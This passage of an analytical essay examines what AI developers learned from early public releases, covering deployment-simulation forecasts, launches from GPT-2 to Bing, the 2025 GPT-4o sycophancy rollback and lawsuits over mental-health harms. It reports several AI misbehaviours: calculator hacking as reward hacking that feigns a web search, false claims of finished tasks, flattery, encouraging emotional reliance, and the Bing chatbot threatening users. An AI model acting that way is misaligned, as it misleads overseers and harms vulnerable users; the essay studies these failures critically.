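| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues stress that their method won 8 of 11 comparisons where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and only 3 of 9 where it changed less. This emphasis is reasonable because large changes matter most. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, so it has to allow for the possibility that any forecast is worse than assuming no change.

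The forecasts in the table also differ from the ones OpenAI had before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was out. Those forecasts were not significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.64) or using estimates from the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The team then made the simulation more realistic and froze new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anybody looked at the results. After correcting errors in the comparison data, they found an advantage over the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The study supports the method, but less firmly than the 92% suggests.

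The largest forecasting error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, meaning the model earns credit in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the error to the simulation, because replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 didn't reproduce the real rate either. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main mismatch.

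Calculator hacking is also the method's best success in finding something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found it only after release. When the team later ran its automated search on replayed conversations, the search picked out the behaviour. The team knows of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over these releases, so public use revealed only one novel failure to OpenAI, and a replay before launch would have caught it. But one success in hindsight, on a fairly common failure, doesn't show that the search would catch the next one.

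The method wouldn't catch very rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Spotting a new kind of failure takes more cases than counting a known kind, because somebody has to notice the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would recognise a new kind after it had appeared ten times. On that assumption, even the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 could rule out only new kinds of failure more common than about 1 in 35,000.

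After public release, a company that only samples its traffic can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations had about a 7% chance of appearing at least once in those 700,000. It might have been happening to users every day, and if the sample missed it, OpenAI would have had to learn about it from a complaint, a news story or automated monitoring of every conversation.

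### Conversations from a public dataset

Deployment simulation needs conversations, and the companies that released chatbots early have the most. WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, is a partial substitute for their data. The researchers who built it offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users agreed to have their chats published with identifying details removed.

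Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance. These results are still surprisingly close, given that the chats were two or three years old and involved much weaker models.

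The old WildChat conversations were much worse at predicting misbehaviour on tasks that resemble an agent's work. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, picked out six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools or longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. The prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This isn't surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a greeting. Yet WildChat produced one of the six, calculator hacking, in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in ChatGPT. An outside researcher with access to GPT-5.1 before its launch might have found this failure without any of OpenAI's data.

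Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so it isn't known whether the data predicts behaviour equally well for other companies' models.

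For agents, the better source so far is a company's own staff. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used its coding agent with GPT-5.4, and replayed them with the unreleased GPT-5.5. They couldn't let an untested model act on live systems, so they had another model simulate each tool's responses. At first, a model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original session, the code from that day, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The replays suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI learned this before deploying the model even to its own staff.

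### What a new release adds

A defender of early release can point out that deployment simulation wouldn't exist without earlier releases. OpenAI could replay ChatGPT conversations because hundreds of thousands of people had already had them, so nobody could have simulated the first ChatGPT launch this way. Recent conversations also gave better forecasts than older ones.

That argument justifies having some product in public use, but not hurrying the next one. A developer replacing one chatbot with a slightly better one can keep the old one running, replay last month's conversations through the new model, and fix the failures it finds before release. By releasing the new model a month sooner, the developer would mostly learn things it could have learned from the replay. WildChat weakens the defence further, because a research project with consenting users collected data nearly as useful for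 ordinary chat. A developer without a popular product could pay for something similar.

The defence is stronger for new kinds of product. People start asking for different things when a model can browse, remember them or run for a day without supervision, and their old messages can't show how they will use abilities the old model lacked. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across four similar releases are not evidence about such a jump. Somebody has to try the new ability first, and OpenAI's employees did much of this for its coding agent.

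### Inventive misusers

The 3/p rule assumes that a failure has a fixed frequency, which isn't true when people are trying to cause it. Somebody who wants forbidden help changes approach after each refusal, and a person who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) can post it online, so a failure that nobody had triggered before may happen thousands of times within days. Jones and colleagues tested only misusers who don't adapt. Replaying old conversations doesn't help much either, because the attacks in them were made against an older model.

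Developers can use other models to search for attacks before release, but Jones and colleagues note that such a search can turn up failures too rare to matter and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Their forecasts improve the search a little. In one experiment, they used the forecasts to choose between many attempts by a cheap attacking model and fewer attempts by a more expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the options differed more than a hundredfold in the risk they uncovered, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

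Public use involves far more people than testing does, and they have motives that a paid tester can only imitate. I doubt any test team can match that variety, and it is the best reason to think early release can reveal something that private testing can't.

Learning about attacks through public use also exposes people to harm. A paid tester who finds an attack reports it to the company and nobody is hurt, but a criminal who finds the same attack will use it, and the company may never find out.

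### Harm that builds up slowly

Deployment simulation grades one reply at a time, and some harm doesn't show up in a single reply. The forecast for emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, was a third of the real rate. Even a perfect forecast would only have counted these replies, without showing how a year of them affects a lonely person. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when that misleads or harms them, can also do harm that a single reply doesn't show, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

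Public use causes this kind of harm but may not reveal it. A company's logs record what people typed and what the model replied, but not whether a user stopped seeing friends or a pupil learned less mathematics. To find that out, someone has to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who use the chatbot less or not at all. A developer could measure effects on individuals this way in a trial with a few thousand volunteers, and could start the trial before a public launch.

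No trial of that size can show how chatbots affect whole school systems or public debate, and Gans's case against laboratory testing is strongest for these effects. But they come from chatbots in general, so researchers can study them in products people already use, whether or not the next model is released early.

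## What did the launches from GPT-2 to Bing teach?

Between February 2019 and February 2023, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft launched five language systems that people still cite in arguments about early release. For each launch, it matters what the company learned, whether anyone had foreseen it, whether a release to fewer users would have revealed it, and what the company changed afterwards. Of the five, GPT-3 best supports the companies' case for early release, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot supports it least.

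### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and at first published only a version with 124 million. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The post's examples of misuse were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing.

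OpenAI then released three larger versions of GPT-2. This was a real staged release, because OpenAI said before releasing the last one that a partner's findings or signs of misuse could still change the plan.

| Month (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
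| August | 774 million | Readers find its articles nearly as credible as real ones; detecting them is hard |
| November | 1.5 billion | Slightly more convincing than the last version; no strong evidence of misuse |

Most of the findings came from researchers OpenAI had given access to. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes work by two Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped choose the samples. In a later Cornell survey, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could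 train GPT-2 further to write propaganda.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred came from a machine, only about 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a working detector might need 99.9% accuracy or better, which would raise that share to about 91%.

None of this research required a public release. The release added nine months of public use, in which OpenAI found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no actual cases. That is weak evidence of safety, because people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that people were seriously misusing GPT-2, and a 20% chance that OpenAI would notice if they were. Nine months without a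 known case should have lowered their estimate of serious misuse only to about 17%.

The delay also protected people less over time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described an independent researcher who announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

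### Was the caution a mistake?

In 2019, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating GPT-2's danger. According to CSET, they suspected the company of seeking publicity and complained that withholding the model made the work harder to check. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, even if they didn't find GPT-2 especially risky. *OpenAI*, an open letter in The Gradient, urged the company to publish the model. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had adopted a staged release for a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

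As far as anyone knows, the critics were right that GPT-2 would do little damage. thezvi replies that this is obvious only in hindsight, and that iterative deployment is meant to test such a guess while the developer can still switch the model off. The second point fits GPT-2 less well, because OpenAI could hold back the next version but couldn't recall one whose weights it had published.

In 2025 OpenAI called its caution over GPT-2 "outsized" and attributed it to its former belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI seems to have changed the wording, since thezvi quoted the passage with "disproportionate" in place of "outsized".

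Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 release and objected to this account. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025), Brundage said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the launch "foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment". He said that none of the caution was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify holding a model back.

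The 2019 posts support Brundage's account. In them, OpenAI attributed its caution to concern about misuse of machine-written text and did not mention AGI arriving suddenly. There is some support for OpenAI's version too. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research if it was to succeed in building AGI. But such practice would be just as useful if AI improved gradually.

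If the staged release of GPT-2 was an overreaction, the lesson is to ship sooner. Brundage sees it instead as iterative deployment done carefully, which would make it an argument for keeping the checks between steps. Nolan points out that OpenAI's 2025 statement doesn't mention staged deployment.

### GPT-3

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers. In June 2020 it began giving developers access through an application programming interface (API), which let them build products on the model. OpenAI could therefore watch how people used GPT-3 and cut off anyone who broke the rules, which it could not do with GPT-2.

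OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the best-documented case from these years for learning by deployment. Brundage is the first of its eight authors, so his complaint about GPT-2 was not a rejection of iterative deployment. OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading content. Once people were using GPT-3, OpenAI caught and stopped hundreds of actors misusing it for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

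The surprise was only partial, because spam was already on OpenAI's list of feared misuses in February 2019, and the company had seen people discussing it that November. OpenAI wrote that it had anticipated some of the misuse but had not expected it to be so common. Even so, knowing which misuse is common is valuable to a company with limited staff to look for it. OpenAI had written its rules and built its monitoring around the wrong threat, and it changed both as real cases came in.

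OpenAI's second lesson was that one of its safeguards barely worked. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. In a pilot study of longer output, it found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

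OpenAI also found that academic tests were a poor guide to the risks it saw in practice. Some covered one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped many different problems together as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike anything a customer would write. So OpenAI developed its own measures of toxic output and its own classifiers, programs that flag content such as hate speech or self-harm. It then used the classifiers to filter the training data for later models.

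The need for that filtering was less of a discovery, because OpenAI could have learned of it by reading GPT-3's training data. OpenAI admitted that it had not removed toxic material from that data as aggressively as it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. It then put the model into a product, which makes GPT-3 an early release in the sense used here.

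OpenAI learned most of these lessons while it still controlled who could sign up for GPT-3. The model began as a private beta, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list only shortly before it published the lessons in March 2022, saying that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. The pilot on long output involved a small number of customers. But the beta could reach many people beyond the approved developers, since each developer could build a product for others. OpenAI did not publish the number of users or the dates on which it first saw each kind of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how early in the beta the lessons came.

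GPT-3 shows that a company can learn about misuse from a restricted release if some of the people it admits have bad intentions. A trial limited to OpenAI's staff would probably not have produced any medical spam. But this doesn't justify opening the system to everyone, and OpenAI described its own approach as learning as much as possible "at small scale" before launching more widely.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

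Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, in November 2022 and took down its public demo within days. The model had produced convincing nonsense, including a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass, as Matsakis recounted in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (2023). A research director at Meta said in a statement that year that large language models tend to "generate text that may appear authentic, but is inaccurate".

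That tendency was already known in 2022. OpenAI had noted in its first GPT-2 post that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It was also easy to find. If a model makes something up in one answer out of ten, a tester needs only about 30 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and a few scientists asking about their own fields could have judged whether Galactica was fit for research. Meta learned little about the failure itself from public use. It may have learned how little patience people would have with false science from a tool built for scientists, but that lesson is more about the product than about safety.

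OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month with the same fault. At launch, it warned users that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes responded to harmful instructions. People kept using it anyway. One likely reason is that ChatGPT was a general assistant and did not claim to organise scientific knowledge, so users had less cause to treat a false answer as a scandal.

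It is harder to say what ChatGPT's mass use taught about safety. Millions of people certainly tried things that OpenAI's testers had not, and OpenAI must have learned about new ways around the model's refusals. But the company has not described ChatGPT's lessons in nearly as much detail as those from the much smaller GPT-3 beta, which filled a long post. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI called the ChatGPT launch "a Rorschach test" that people in the field saw as a setback or as a "learning opportunity", depending on what they expected of AI, but it gave no example of a lesson.

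The launch of ChatGPT did add unpaid expert testing. Researchers in various fields tried to get dangerous information out of it and posted the results, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Most of them used a public version that already had safety training. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks access to early versions. Testing by specialists before release is better for finding out what a model could do for a weapons maker, since they know what to ask and can report the results in private.

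Mass use is a better way to learn about the social effects Gans describes, such as how schools cope once most pupils can get an essay written for free. But the first popular chatbot would have revealed most of those effects no matter when it was released.

### Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine. Within days it was insulting and threatening people. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

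Users had already reported very similar behavior. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled what Roose and others saw three months later. According to Matsakis, another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know what the bot was.

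Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. It told the Verge that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020 and had used what it learned. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) traced complaints back to November. But Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reports that Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

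Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4 in its Indian tests, then confirmed in 2026 that it had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which relays an investigation by the New Yorker. This doesn't prove that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, but it makes less convincing the possible defence that the Indian complaints concerned a weaker model and so said little about the one Microsoft launched. Even a complaint about a weaker model is a reason to check whether the next model does the same thing.

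Microsoft had other warnings. In 2016, users got its Twitter chatbot, Tay, to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it less than 24 hours after its release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on GPT-2, cited Tay and warned that anyone building a product should expect malicious prompts. Before the Bing launch, OpenAI also advised Microsoft to slow down, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

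The launch taught Microsoft something about what caused the chatbot's problems. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft's explanation was that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also had not fully foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment, in a few cases for two hours. It argued that a product like this "can't be done solely in the lab".

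Microsoft's own figures suggest that testing before release could have done more. In a follow-up post, the company said that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, or roughly 25 questions and their replies. By the 3/p rule, 300 ordinary conversations would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one that long. A tester who knew about Tay could also have argued with the chatbot for an afternoon. Neither approach was certain to produce the outburst that Roose got, but both would have tested the conditions that Microsoft later blamed.

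Microsoft fixed the problem within days by limiting people to five questions per session and 50 per day. It then raised the session limit to six and let users choose between a more precise and a more creative style. This speed supports the view that companies correct faults quickly once a system is in use. But Microsoft could have set the same limit before launch and raised it gradually while watching what happened.

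Even then, people had to join a waiting list to use the new Bing, but Microsoft admitted more than a million of them within two weeks, according to the company's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. The waiting list gave little protection because Microsoft was adding people far faster than it was learning about the chatbot.

The wide release put pressure on Microsoft to fix a failure that a smaller release had already exposed. Gupta's forum complaint got no useful response for three months, while Roose's story made the front page and Microsoft changed the product almost at once. A defender of the launch could say that publicity achieved what the forum posts had not, and this may well be how large companies work. But Microsoft could have found reason enough to act by reading its own forum.

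### New, foreseen or already reported

The table below lists the main lessons from the five launches. The last column gives the smallest group known to have been enough to show each lesson.

| Lesson | Status | Who was enough to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Software can't reliably detect machine-written text (GPT-2) | Expected to be hard; the accuracy figures were new | OpenAI's researchers and partners |
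| Limits on output length hardly reduce misuse (GPT-3) | New | A few customers in a pilot |
| Spam and racist role-play are common misuses (GPT-3) | Spam foreseen, but not how common it would be | Developers in a restricted beta, and their users |
| Academic tests miss many real risks (GPT-3) | New in its details | Developers in a restricted beta, and their users |
| Models write convincing falsehoods (Galactica, ChatGPT) | Foreseen | OpenAI's staff in 2019 |
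| Long sessions can change a chatbot's tone (Bing) | New as an explanation | Unknown; Microsoft described it after a week of preview |
| The chatbot insults and threatens users (Bing) | Already reported but not acted on | Users in a regional test |

The "foreseen" label needs some care, because a long enough list of worries will include almost any problem. OpenAI's 2019 list even included misuses "we can't yet anticipate". A prediction is useful only if a company can use it to decide what to fix or where to look. By that standard, OpenAI had not really foreseen its spam problem, and it learned something worth knowing from GPT-3's users. Meta learned nothing comparable from Galactica, because the model's main failing was a well-known property of every such model.

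The table may also leave out lessons that the companies never published. OpenAI could have learned a great deal about jailbreaks from ChatGPT and kept it quiet to avoid helping attackers. But a company that cites safety lessons as a reason for releasing early has a strong motive to describe some of them, and the lessons OpenAI has described in most detail came from a product with a waiting list.

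## What have launches since 2024 taught, and at what cost?

The best-documented launch failure since 2024 is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's testers had sensed something wrong before the launch, so the release mostly confirmed a warning the company already had. AI companies have learned more from public use about people in crisis and organised misuse, and users, their families and strangers have suffered much of the harm.

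### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included newer data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

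A made-up example shows how training can favor flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The update did well on fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people who got the update in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. They drew on a New York Times investigation that interviewed more than 40 current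 and former OpenAI employees.

The expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, were less happy. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, this testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff had identified the sycophancy before the launch. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in over-the-top language, and that employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

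OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its metrics. It says it launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got the reply that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to an older version of the model, which took about a day.

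The older version was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to an update from late March, shortly after Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. It therefore removed the most obvious flattery within days but left a milder form in use, and GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

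### What the launch added

OpenAI knew a good deal about sycophancy before April 2025. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a launch check. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) notes that researchers had published plenty of work on the problem. Any tester could have checked for it by describing a bad business plan to the model and seeing how it responded.

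A smaller release might not have been enough to reveal the fault. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, and their response favoured launching it. A larger test would have produced the same misleading result with more precision, because it measured approval and return visits, and flattery can raise both. The full launch produced a different kind of evidence, as people described the fault in words, compared screenshots and made fun of it in public. OpenAI could have got much of that by asking a few thousand volunteers for written feedback. After the rollback, it said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for such feedback in some cases.

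Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust tests and A/B results over its testers. Lambert is more sympathetic, estimating that the company had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good, and saying that researchers naturally trust a measurement over a gut feeling. He also rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only because people complained. His explanation also fits the evidence about daily return visits, since a company that picks the version people return to most can end up with a flattering model without intending to.

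After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. These are useful changes to pre-release testing, but OpenAI already knew enough to make them a month earlier.

The more surprising lesson was how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that many had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which it "didn't see as much even a year ago" and had not made a main focus of its safety work. A lab could hardly have predicted how many people would do this, but OpenAI could have learned it from the conversations people were already having with earlier versions, without launching the April update.

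### People in crisis

OpenAI had an earlier warning in March 2025, when people began emailing Altman and other leaders describing incredible conversations in which ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this alerted the company to behaviour it "hadn't seen before". The emails support the case for learning from use, since the company's own tests had not raised this concern. But OpenAI couldn't tell how common these conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

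Some employees had worried about this five years earlier. In 2020, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". One researcher with access to the model could find the failure, but couldn't learn how many people would encounter it.

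In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and MIT studied ChatGPT's wider effects by analysing survey responses from more than 4,000 users and running a month-long trial with 981 people. The new, more humanlike voice made no difference, though OpenAI had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. Still, OpenAI had this result before the April launch, and got it by studying the existing product.

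OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users showed signs of distress. The third column converts its percentages into numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time. The last two columns describe OpenAI's 3 October update to GPT-5.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fall in poor replies in real use | Score on a hard test, before and after |
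|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 50% to 97% |

The categories overlap, so their numbers can't be added together. The numbers also include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, and don't measure how many it made worse. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such rare figures a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce a rate of about 0.1% from false positives alone.

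The improvements are probably real, but OpenAI set the standard for a good reply and did most of the measuring. It gave no starting rate for poor replies in real use, so a 65% fall could leave few or many. Clinicians working with the company compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers to difficult conversations, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a team from Stanford and Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries, which are meant to help with risks that become clear only over time, but it still calls this a difficult, long-term challenge.

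These figures are some of the best evidence for the companies' argument. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a random group of 981 users has about a 50% chance of including no such person. Studying a hundred such people would require about 140,000 users. Few trials are that large, and a responsible one might turn away people in crisis.

But ChatGPT passed a million users within days of its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI published these estimates almost three years later. OpenAI had enough users to learn from long before then, but no one was counting, and more launches couldn't make up for that.

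According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August. The older GPT-5 scored only 27% on the hard test for psychosis and similar problems. By the definition used here, the August launch was an early release. It may also have been the right choice, because waiting harms people too when a new model is clearly safer than the one it replaces. The realistic alternative was to leave people with GPT-4o for another two months, and GPT-4o seems to have been worse.

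### What the courts have and haven't found

The Times investigation uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters can establish that a crisis happened and often what the chatbot wrote, but they usually can't prove that the person would have been well without the chatbot. Families are asking courts to decide that question.

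The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day they sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledges that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. OpenAI's responsibility for Raine's death remains an allegation. He died two weeks before the April update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update can't have played any part.

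A week after the suit, OpenAI said it was beginning to send some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes this as part of a 120-day plan that also included stronger protections for teenagers. OpenAI didn't need another launch to discover that ChatGPT handled some of these conversations badly. As with Bing, the changes came soon after the problem became public.

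Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. This is the claim most relevant to early release, and the public evidence supports only part of it. OpenAI has confirmed that testers had doubts about an April 2025 update, but that doesn't establish that anyone warned of psychological danger before GPT-4o first came out in May 2024.

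In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, including one from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had made his son believe that a character like his was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). If the allegations are right, ChatGPT contributed to a death after the October 2025 improvements.

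State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight other states filed separate suits on 14 October. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI deceptively advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. The states also accuse the company of hurrying from one model to the next with too little safety testing.

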